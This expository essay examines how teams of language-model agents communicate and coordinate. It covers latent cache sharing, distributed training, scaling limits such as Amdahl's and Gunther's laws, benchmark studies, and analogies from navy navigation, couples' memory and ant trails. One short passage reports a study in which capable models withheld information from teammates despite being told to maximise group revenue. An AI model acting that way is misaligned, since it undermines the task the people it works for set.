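### Teams that share one model

Agents that run the same model can read each other's caches without a translator. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called LatentMAS. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. The first three write no text. Each feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, up to 80 times, and then passes its whole cache to the next agent. The solver writes the answer.

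Compared with similar teams that exchanged text, LatentMAS was about four times as fast and produced 71% to 84% fewer text tokens. Accuracy improved by an average of 2.8% when the agents worked in turn and 4.6% when several specialists reported to a summariser. Some individual gains are too small to mean much. On two mathematics tests with 30 problems each, a gain of 3.3 percentage points is one more correct answer.

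Zou and colleagues also prove that passing a cache gives the same result as giving the next agent everything its predecessor read and produced. Any extra information that LatentMAS carries compared with text must therefore come from the hidden states that the agents never turn into words. The researchers calculate that one such state could hold as much information as several hundred tokens. This is a theoretical maximum that depends on an assumption about how models represent meaning, and the gains in accuracy are far smaller.

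Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in a later paper, *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, that much of a cache is unnecessary or even harmful. They sent only one layer's cache. To choose the layer, they ran the receiving agent with the full cache and with each layer's cache alone, then picked the layer that kept the agent's hidden states closest to those from the full cache. They did this once for each model, with 350 sample questions, and used the same layer for every task.

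This cut the data by a factor of 28 to 36, depending on how many layers the model had, and made the system up to three times as fast as LatentMAS. Accuracy was also higher, by up to 23.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sending less data filters out material that distracts the receiver. But they describe the results as comparable to those of teams that exchange text, with gains on several tasks. Internal messages save these teams a lot of time, but there is much weaker evidence that they make the agents more capable.

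Agents with different specialties can share part of a cache if they run the same base model with different adapters. *LRAgent* (Jeon, Ha and Kim, 2026) uses three such agents to plan, use tools and review the work, all with the same growing context. The base model's part of the cache is almost the same for each agent, so the system keeps one copy and stores the adapters' contributions separately in compressed form. Compared with separate caches, throughput was up to 2.46 times as high, and the wait before the agents began to write was up to 4.44 times shorter.

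Average accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, compared with up to 5.3 when the agents shared everything and ignored the differences between their adapters. Jeon and colleagues ran all three agents on one GPU, so they shared the cache by reading the same memory. If the agents were on different servers, the cache would have to cross a network.

Sending the cache could still be worthwhile for a single handover. A 50,000-token cache for Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up 4.9 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link carries in about four seconds, while an agent would need ten seconds to write a 500-token summary. But if all 1,000 agents sent such a cache in every ten-second round, the network would have to carry 490 gigabytes a second, compared with 0.2 megabytes a second for the summaries.

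Combining caches from many agents is also harder than adding notes to a blackboard. Methods such as LatentMAS join caches in sequence, so the result depends on the order they arrive in. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way to merge them that ignores duplicates and gives the same result in any order. People still couldn't read the entries directly, so the checks that protect a shared store of text would be much harder to apply. LatentMAS can turn its hidden states into text for inspection, but the text may leave out something the next agent uses.

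### Training one model at distant sites

Training sends far more data between machines than a conversation between agents does. In the usual method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they combine their proposed changes to the weights. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of changes is 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of 10 gigabits a second. If computing a step takes five seconds, the chips are idle most of the time.

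The sites can avoid most of this by exchanging changes less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for many steps before the sites combine their total changes. With an exchange every 100 steps, the 16 seconds would add an average of 0.16 seconds, or about 3%, to each step.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which could make the final model worse. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that this drift did little harm to models with billions of parameters. They exchanged one part of the model at a time, continued training during the transfer and sent the numbers at lower precision. Together these changes cut the bandwidth needed about 100-fold, with similar quality.

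*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger test, in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. It performed about as well as models trained with similar amounts of computation in a single data centre. But it was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion, so the result doesn't show that the largest models could be trained this way.

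Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to spread out because much of the work is writing the attempts. To train the 32-billion-parameter model in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), computers in different places wrote attempts and sent them to a central trainer, which periodically sent back new weights. The computers could keep working with slightly old weights, so they didn't have to stop when a link was slow.

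These methods work over slow links because each site can do a lot of useful work before it needs data from the others. They don't make it practical to split every layer of the trained model between distant sites, because that would still take about two exchanges per layer for every token. Each site also needs enough chips, with fast links between them, to hold and train a full copy of the model. A thousand laptops that can each hold only a small part of the model would again have to exchange data at every step.

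## When does coordination cost more than extra agents contribute?

Even if messages arrived instantly, 1,000 agents would rarely finish a job 1,000 times as fast as one. Some steps have to wait for others, and the agents use time and tokens to keep each other informed. Engineers worked out how such overhead grows long before anyone built teams of language models.

### Three limits on adding workers

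Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be divided limits the gain from extra processors. If *N* workers can share a fraction *p* of the work, the job gets faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, including one hour of planning and combining results that only one agent can do. If 1,000 agents split the other nine hours of work, that part takes about 32 seconds. The whole job still takes just over an hour, so it runs 9.9 times faster, and adding more agents could never make it more than ten times faster. If only half the work could be divided, the limit would be two times faster.

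*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people who work with AI agents, where the part that can't be divided is the human thinking that a new problem requires. The paper also mentions a counterargument from 1988, Gustafson's law, that extra workers can take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. After the hour of planning, 1,000 agents could each work for nine hours and do 9,000 hours of work instead of nine. This uses the agents much better, as long as planning the larger job and combining its results don't also take much longer.

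Frederick Brooks, who had managed software projects at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because every pair of workers may need to coordinate. A group of *n* workers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for 1,000. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, point out that this formula counts possible links, not messages. If the 1,000 agents communicated only with a coordinator, there would be 1,000 links, but the coordinator would have to read everything they sent.

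Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law combines the two limits:

*S* = *N* / (1 + α(*N* − 1) + β*N*(*N* − 1))

α is the share of the work that only one worker can do at a time, and β measures the delay from keeping workers consistent with one another. The formula is the same as Amdahl's when β is zero, but if β is above zero, adding workers beyond some point slows the group down. The table shows the speed-up when α is 0.1, with two invented values of β.

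| Agents | β = 0 (Amdahl) | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

In the ten-hour job, a β of 0.0001 means each extra agent adds 3.6 seconds of coordination. At that rate, 999 extra agents add about an hour, and all 1,000 agents together are slightly slower than a team of ten. If each extra agent adds 36 seconds, 1,000 agents take longer than one agent working alone.

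### Small teams of programming agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Amdahl's law holds for language models. Teams of up to five agents, all running the same model, completed programming projects with 20 subtasks each. In the most divisible projects, 18 subtasks were independent, while in the least divisible, 16 depended on one another. Under Amdahl's law, five agents could complete the most divisible projects at most 3.6 times as fast as one agent, and the least divisible at most 1.2 times as fast.

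When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, divisible projects gained the most from extra agents, as the law predicts, but the median speed-up across all projects was only 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median was 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. These teams sent more messages, spent more rounds without finishing anything and overwrote each other's files. They had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned subtasks.

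Letting agents choose did have one advantage. Teammates could take over work that a slow agent hadn't started, so the team spent less time waiting for its slowest member.

Token use often rose faster than speed. On the least divisible projects, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. A team could still be worth the extra tokens if it solved problems that a single agent with the same budget couldn't.

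### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a way of organising agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the six benchmarks ranged from financial analysis to software repair. Every configuration for a given task had the same tools and a similar budget, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

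They compared a single agent with four team designs:

- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task among three agents and reviews their results.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also talk to each other.

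The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much the best and worst team designs changed it. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
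| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and team designs, teams performed about the same as a single agent (−0.3%). This average is not very informative, because teams did far better on one benchmark and far worse on another.

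One PlanCraft task was to craft a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent did this in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite in a grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary, but the team still spent tokens discussing the task.

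On the financial tasks, a single agent searched one source after another and ran out of budget before covering them in depth. In a centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered company filings and a third covered the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. This supports the claim by Tomašev and colleagues that financial research suits a team. The single agent had the same tools as the team and did worse, which also partly answers the objection that one agent with the same tools would be just as capable.

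### Turns, tokens and a 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues measured coordination by counting turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns. Independent teams took 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Independent agents sent one another no messages, so their extra turns can't be message overhead, although the paper sometimes describes these figures that way.

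With a fixed token budget, taking more turns leaves fewer tokens for each. If an attempt used 4,800 tokens, a single agent could use about 670 per turn and a hybrid team only about 110. Some of the losses on PlanCraft may therefore come from agents having too few tokens per turn to reason well. Matching the budgets is a fair way to test whether coordination is a good use of tokens, but deployed teams often have a much larger budget than a single agent would.

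The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

where *T* is the total number of turns and *n* the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. For 1,000 agents it would give roughly 400,000, but the formula comes from averages for teams of up to four, so nobody should rely on it at that size. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in a team of seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most from debate in a smaller team.

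Their most widely applicable finding is that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less to gain while the coordination overhead stays the same. The averages in the table don't all fit this rule. Decentralised teams gained a little on Workbench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and three of the four team designs did worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where it scored 34.4%.

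### How far the pattern can be trusted

The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. It predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. On configurations left out of the fitting, the formula explained about 37% of the variation in success. A version with only general ability and the number of tools and agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added very little.

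The regression also found no significant direct effect of overhead on success (*p* = 0.61), but this doesn't show that overhead is harmless. The researchers used a single overhead value for each team design across all benchmarks, so the regression couldn't easily separate the effect of overhead from the other differences between hybrid and independent teams.

Two of the formula's coefficients determine the threshold. The first, the general effect of adding agents, is estimated at 0.040 (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.155). The second, −0.236, describes how that effect changes as the single agent's score rises. Dividing the first by the second gives the point at which extra agents stop helping. Since the first could be positive, negative or zero, the exact figure of 45% is very uncertain.

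The second coefficient, which represents the loss of benefit, is also less secure than it looks. Its *p*-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the loss of benefit their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains significant in this stricter analysis. But that term shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent tend to be easier for every design, not that teams become less useful.

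In a separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). The published scores give this result if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. Each score came from only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of ±20 percentage points. The best of four scores will often beat a single low score by luck, which makes the threshold look more accurate than it is.

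In the peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. Their formula chose the best design for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it. For three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that a hybrid team would be best, but the hybrid team wasn't best for any of them.

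The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records, but teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Independent teams, for instance, failed 63.0% of tasks on average, compared with 53.4% for a single agent. An unchecked mistake may waste a lot of work without making the final answer wrong.

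The broad pattern is more reliable than any of these numbers. All four teams did much better than the single agent on financial analysis and much worse on crafting.

### What goes wrong between agents

Some of the overhead of a team comes from agents misunderstanding one another. Kim and colleagues built on a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Specification failures come from how the task or roles are set up, as when two agents both treat the same file as their responsibility. Misalignment arises between agents, for example when one ignores information from another. Verification failures occur when the result goes unchecked or the check misses a mistake.

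A coordinator prevented some errors and caused others. Agents working alone left out something they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or disputes over who should do a task, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. The extra links in hybrid teams seem to have caused confusion without making the agents more successful.

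Agents can also fail to share information when sharing has no downside for them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told agents to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that couldn't cooperate from those that could but didn't. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing from it. A small reward for sharing helped those models, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked the skill to cooperate.

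Small teams can have these problems too. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

### Benefits that shrink as models improve

Mingyan Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Single-Agent or Multi-Agent Systems? Why Not Both?* that teams of agents help less as the underlying models improve. A single frontier model often outperformed a team in this work, which Kim and colleagues cite. The finding fits what Yan saw at Cognition, where a better model removed the need to split the writing of an edit between two models.

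The software-repair results in the scaling study show the same pattern, although each is based on only 20 tasks.

| Model | Alone | Best team of the same model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 70% |

The weakest models gained the most, which is encouraging for lightweight agents. But a team of GPT-5 nano agents solved only about half as many tasks as one GPT-5 agent. The teams in this experiment were small and had fixed budgets, so larger teams might have closed more of the gap.

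Adding a strong coordinator to a team of weak agents didn't work well either. On BrowseComp-Plus, a centralised team in which GPT-5 directed GPT-5 nano agents scored 19%, while a team of only GPT-5 agents scored 34%. When GPT-5 nano directed GPT-5 agents, the score was 21%. These results count against using small agents to gather material for a large model that makes the decisions, at least when the small agents haven't been trained for the job.

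A team can still help a better model. Among the newer models that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, but Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%. How much a team can add depends on how well a single agent already does the task. That keeps changing. GPT-5.4, for example, scored much higher with the search tool from Vuong and colleagues. Teams may help on a benchmark today but not a year later, though people who need a team can move on to harder problems.

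### Eight agents and a surgical team

Wu and colleagues had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, using the same model and instructions throughout. Token use per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose again.

The paper calls eight agents the empirical optimum, but this doesn't mean that eight agents used the fewest tokens, because the total rose with every increase in team size. The average per agent can fall simply because more agents share a fixed number of planning tokens. For example, if planning an application took 6,400 tokens, each agent used 1,000, and coordination took 100 times the square of the number of agents, the average would be lowest at eight agents even though the total would rise with each agent added.

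| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 8 | 20,800 | 2,600 |
| 32 | 140,800 | 4,400 |

In this invented case, eight agents have the lowest average but use nearly three times as many tokens as one. To judge whether the extra agents were worth it, a developer would need to compare the applications' quality and how long they took to build. Wu and colleagues report token use for the different team sizes, but not quality or speed.

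The second part of the study adapts an idea from Brooks, who suggested organising programmers like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one person who does the central work. In the study's version, a coordinator divides the job, gives each part to a specialist and combines the results. Specialists mostly communicate through the coordinator, so the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square.

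On five web applications, the surgical team completed an average of 84% of the required features, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an earlier multi-agent system that also gives its agents roles. However, the surgical team used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long, so its structure may not account for all of the improvement. It also completed more than Claude Code, which Wu and colleagues treat as a single agent, by 85.7% to 82.0%. It used about the same number of tokens as Claude Code but took a third longer.

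The 3.7-percentage-point difference from Claude Code is probably too small to mean anything. The surgical team built the same five kinds of application in both comparisons, but its score for the equipment-borrowing system was 78% in one and 100% in the other. Wu and colleagues also didn't test the surgical team at different sizes, so the experiment doesn't show that this structure lets a team grow past eight agents without the usual coordination overhead.

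### What a shared store could save

Routing messages through a coordinator reduces the number of links between agents, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck. A shared store also reduces the number of links, because agents can leave notes in it instead of sending messages.

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the example produces one 100-token finding per ten-second round. If every agent sent its finding to all the others, they would exchange 999,000 messages, and each agent would have to read 99,900 tokens per round. With a shared store, the agents write 1,000 notes, and each agent reads only the 2,000 tokens its query returns, enough for about 20 notes. Total reading falls from about 100 million tokens per round to 2 million. Agents also don't need to know who could use their findings, and agents that join later can still read them.

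Kim and colleagues left this design out of their study because they considered classical blackboards a poor fit for agents that communicate in ordinary language. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used something closer to it in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, one of which acts as chief executive and hires the rest. The agents share files, an archive and a message board. For each channel on the board, an agent can choose to receive every post, only previews or nothing, and it can still search the posts it didn't receive.

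With eight hired agents, the team scored 39.0% on a set of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. But teams also used more tokens. Across 12 benchmarks, a single agent that kept thinking until it had used as many tokens as a team achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The main benefit of teams was speed. The researchers calculated that teams needed about a third as long to reach similar average scores.

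Two other models, which hadn't received this training, scored lower on 12 of 16 benchmarks each with the same setup, so having a board and an archive wasn't enough to make agents good at teamwork. As training went on, the teams performed better and used more computation to communicate. The agents could also send direct messages, so these results don't show how much computation the shared material saved.

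A store also leaves some coordination overhead in place. A 100-token note would use a fifth of the 500 tokens that an agent in the example writes per round. Two agents can start the same task before either has recorded it, and conflicting writes have to be resolved. The Super Mario scenery in Yan's example came from a misunderstanding, and a store would have helped only if one agent had recorded its interpretation and another had noticed the mistake. Of the failures in the taxonomy, a store can help with some of those between agents, but it doesn't make instructions clearer or check results.

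In Gunther's formula, 1,000 agents with α at 0.1 and β at 0.0001 have a speed-up of 5.0. A store that removed all the overhead between agents would reduce β to zero and raise the speed-up to 9.9. If agents then had to queue for the store, and this raised α to 0.15, the speed-up would fall to 6.6.

Beyond that point, only a more divisible job would help. If just 0.1% of the work had to happen in sequence, as might be true of a search through a huge archive, 1,000 agents that didn't need to coordinate could finish it 500 times as fast as one.

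## What human groups and insect colonies show about distributed thinking

Navies divided calculations between people long before distributed computing existed. In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Hutchins (1995) treats a warship's navigation team and its instruments as a single cognitive system, an approach known as distributed cognition. Hutchins argues that a group can have abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from its members alone.

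### One position fix

One sailor can navigate a ship on the open sea, but near land the crew needs a new position about every three minutes, which takes a team. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the procedure on a helicopter carrier in San Diego harbour. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them. The table follows one of the three bearings, using an invented number.

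| Person | Instrument | Part of the calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bearing taker | Alidade (a sight with a compass scale) | Measures the landmark's direction | 045 on the scale |
| Bearing taker | Intercom | Reports the number to the bridge | 045 in speech |
| Recorder | Log | Writes the number down and repeats it | 045 on paper |
| Plotter | Hoey (a kind of protractor) | Turns the number back into a direction | A line on the chart |
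| Plotter | Chart | Combines the line with two others | A small triangle around the ship's position |

A bearing of 045 means the landmark lies to the northeast, so the ship is somewhere on a line running southwest from it. A line from a second landmark fixes the position, and a line from a third checks it. If a bearing taker reads 054 instead of 045 for a landmark 2,000 yards away, the line misses the ship by about 300 yards, and the triangle formed by the three lines usually grows.

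The instruments also save the crew some arithmetic. In an example from Hutchins (2007), a navigator sets a pair of dividers to the distance between two of the ship's positions on the chart, holds them against a scale and reads 1,500 yards. If the ship took three minutes to travel between them, dropping two zeros gives its speed, 15 knots. This works because an hour has 20 three-minute periods and a nautical mile has about 2,000 yards. Nearly all navigators can use the rule, but few know why it works.

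Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* quotes Hutchins as saying that each step is trivial for the person who does it, yet the steps together compute the ship's position. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins observed that teams made surprisingly frequent errors in these steps but caught and corrected virtually all of them. Sailors start with the simple jobs and work their way up to plotting, so whoever notices a mistake has usually done the job that produced it. Sailors in different jobs also think about the same number differently. A bearing taker may see only three digits, while a plotter has to picture a direction and may notice that it makes no sense.

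Some ships have an evaluator who watches the work without doing any of it. If the evaluator helped with the calculations, the team might make fewer errors but also catch fewer of those that remained. Like the sailors, identical AI agents would have overlapping knowledge, since each could do the others' jobs, but they would be less varied. If three agents repeat one retrieved claim, their agreement also doesn't check the claim in the way that three separate bearings check a ship's position.

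The navigation team is good evidence that simple steps can add up to a result that nobody worked out alone. But generations of skilled navigators designed the charts, instruments and routines that make the steps simple. When a major mechanical failure disrupted the routine, the crew had to improvise a new way to organise the work, which required much more than reading a scale. Lightweight agents might similarly do well with a procedure designed in advance and struggle when it breaks down.

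### Remembering who knows what

Couples and colleagues divide knowledge less formally than a ship's crew does. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this arrangement transactive memory. Each person remembers some things and knows who remembers the rest. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner et al. (1991) tested the idea with 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months.

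Some participants worked with their partners and others with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined item from one of seven categories, such as food, history or television. The members of each pair couldn't talk to each other. The researchers told some pairs which person should remember which categories and didn't assign categories to the others. After five minutes with a jigsaw puzzle, the members of each pair separated and wrote down every item they remembered. The table shows the average number of items that at least one member of a pair recalled.

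| Pair | No assigned categories | Assigned categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dating couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

In a memory experiment by Wegner and colleagues, couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when they could divide the work as they liked, but less when the researchers assigned categories to each partner. The researchers think couples already had an unspoken arrangement, which the assigned one disrupted. Consistent with this, couples agreed on average about which partner knew more in 5.52 of the seven categories, compared with 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. The couples' advantage without assigned categories was weak, as Wegner and colleagues acknowledge, but their disadvantage with assigned categories was clearer.

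The experiment tested how partners divided the memorising; it did not test how well they could get facts from each other. Strangers who try to remember things together can recall fewer items, according to research summarised in *Features of Successful and Unsuccessful Collaborative Memory Conversations in Long‐Married Couples*.

Wegner (1995) compares transactive memory to a computer network and describes three processes it needs. Members must learn who knows what, assign new information to someone and plan how to find it again. An agent that consults a directory of specialists depends on the same processes. Drexler's method of matching tasks to services would help it choose a specialist, but someone or something would still have to update the directory. Otherwise, two agents might each assume that the other had stored a fact, as can happen in a couple.

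A directory can be much smaller than the knowledge it points to. At 20 tokens per entry, a directory of 1,000 specialists would take up 20,000 tokens, less than a sixth of a 128,000-token window. But Wegner and colleagues point out that some computers can more simply read and write the same storage area. People can't do this because their brains aren't connected. The 1,000 agents in the example have a shared store, so they would need a directory mainly for abilities that the store can't hold, such as skills in a specialist's weights. The couples' results also suggest that a developer who gave new roles to agents that had learned to work together in training might disrupt habits that nobody had written down.

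### How ants find a path and get stuck on it

Ants can coordinate without knowing anything about one another. In 1959, the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the term stigmergy to describe how termites build a nest. The marks one termite leaves in its surroundings prompt the next termite's action. The programs in Hearsay-II responded to changes on the blackboard in much the same way.

Many foraging ants leave a trail of scent, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail and add to it. Suppose one route to food takes a minute each way and another takes two, and equal numbers of ants set out on both. After two minutes, the ants on the short route are back and have marked it twice, while the others have just reached the food and have marked their route once. The next ants are therefore more likely to take the short route and strengthen its scent, so the colony finds the better path without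 any ant comparing the two.

The same feedback can make a colony settle on a path by chance. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues (1990) studied ants on a bridge with two equal branches. Their model gives the probability that the next ant takes branch A as approximately

*P* = (20 + *A*)² / ((20 + *A*)² + (20 + *B*)²)

where *A* and *B* are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch. The first ant is equally likely to take either. If ten ants happen to take A and none take B, the probability of A rises to 69%. At 100 ants to 20, it is 90%.

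Simon Goss and colleagues (1989) showed how this can trap a colony on a longer path. They gave Argentine ants a long path to food and added a shorter one after half an hour, but the ants mostly kept to the long path. By the formula, if 200 ants had used the old path and none the new one, fewer than 1 in 100 would try the new one. If trails evaporated quickly, the colony could abandon a poor path, but it might also lose a good one. Expiry dates on entries in a shared store involve the same tradeoff.

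Stigmergy works well for finding routes, dividing up foraging and building nests, because many workers can each make small attempts, and useful attempts attract more work. It needs no leader, and the loss of one worker hardly matters. It is less suited to problems such as mathematical proofs, where an attempt may not look useful until the last step is in place.

A shared store could trap agents as a trail traps ants if its search program ranked entries by how often agents had used them. An early entry might stay at the top even after someone added a better one. The program could reduce this risk by ranking entries by checked results and occasionally returning new entries.

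Direct communication can also lock a group into a poor choice. Hutchins simulated communities of small neural networks that had to interpret evidence. *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020) quotes his finding that networks that were more persuasive rushed in groups to one interpretation and then responded little to further evidence. He concluded that more communication isn't always better.

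### Otto's notebook

A scent trail serves as a memory for the colony, though it lies outside every ant. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that something outside a person's head can be part of that person's mind. They say that if it does a job we would call cognitive inside the head, we should call it cognitive outside as well. The philosopher Brie Gertler divides their argument into a part about mental processes and a more contentious part about beliefs.

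The second part compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They give four conditions that his notebook meets:

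- Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

They are less sure of the last condition, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a close connection to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. A pencil doesn't do mathematics just because a mathematician is holding it. They also argue that mental states have meaning in themselves, while marks in a notebook mean something only by convention. According to Blomberg, they accept that a team with its instruments can compute, but hold that cognition, as a matter of fact, happens only in brains.

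Clark replies that no single neuron thinks either, so the question is whether the notebook contributes to a larger system that does. He adds that people can reason by picturing a Venn diagram, whose circles get their meaning from convention. If that counts as thinking, not every part of a thought needs a meaning of its own. This answers the strictest version of the objection, but a critic can still say that some part must have its own meaning and that Otto's brain supplies that part.

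### A notebook with thousands of users

The four conditions would be harder to meet with a store shared by thousands of agents. The agents in the example query their store after every 500 tokens, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second only when a search succeeds, which is far from certain in a large store. Meeting the third would be dangerous, because some entries will be false. Checking entries makes the store safer but less like Otto's notebook. The store would usually fail the fourth, since other agents would have written most of what any one agent read.

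The store might instead count as the memory of the whole group. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mental state could partly consist of another's, but Blomberg notes that their account still centres on an individual. Hutchins goes further and attributes memory and perception to the navigation team itself. Robert Rupert thinks that attributing mental states to the team doesn't help explain what it does, even if the team acts as a computer of sorts.

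Blomberg also describes a way to draw the boundary that doesn't depend on beliefs. The philosopher John Haugeland proposed that a component is a group of parts that exchange much more information with one another than with everything outside. If an agent in the example ran alone, its chip would have to read the model's 6 gigabytes of weights 50 times a second, or 300 gigabytes a second. The store sends the agent an average of 800 bytes a second. By this standard, the agent and the store are clearly separate components.

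Whichever philosopher is right, the agents can do the same work, and Otto's first two conditions are still a useful guide for a designer.

### Thirty-nine bits a second

People built science and industry largely by talking and writing, although speech carries very little information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages, or about 18 kilobytes an hour. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on speech and working memory, gives a range of 35 to 40 bits a second and explains that people produce syllables more slowly in languages where each syllable carries more information.

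About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. If each carried only one bit a second, together they would carry about five million times as much information per second as speech. An agent in the example writes 50 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is at most 850 bits a second, or about 22 times the rate of speech.

Human groups can achieve far more than any member could alone, even though people communicate slowly. Ngo's argument that a collective of AGIs could become very powerful relies on a similar comparison with human groups. However, the comparison doesn't show that weak reasoners could do the same, because every person in those groups was already a capable general reasoner. A doctor who hears that a rash appeared after a dose of penicillin can recognise a possible allergy, judge the danger and choose another drug, using knowledge that is mostly absent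 from the message. Language models also share a lot of background knowledge from training, but a small model may infer less from a short message.

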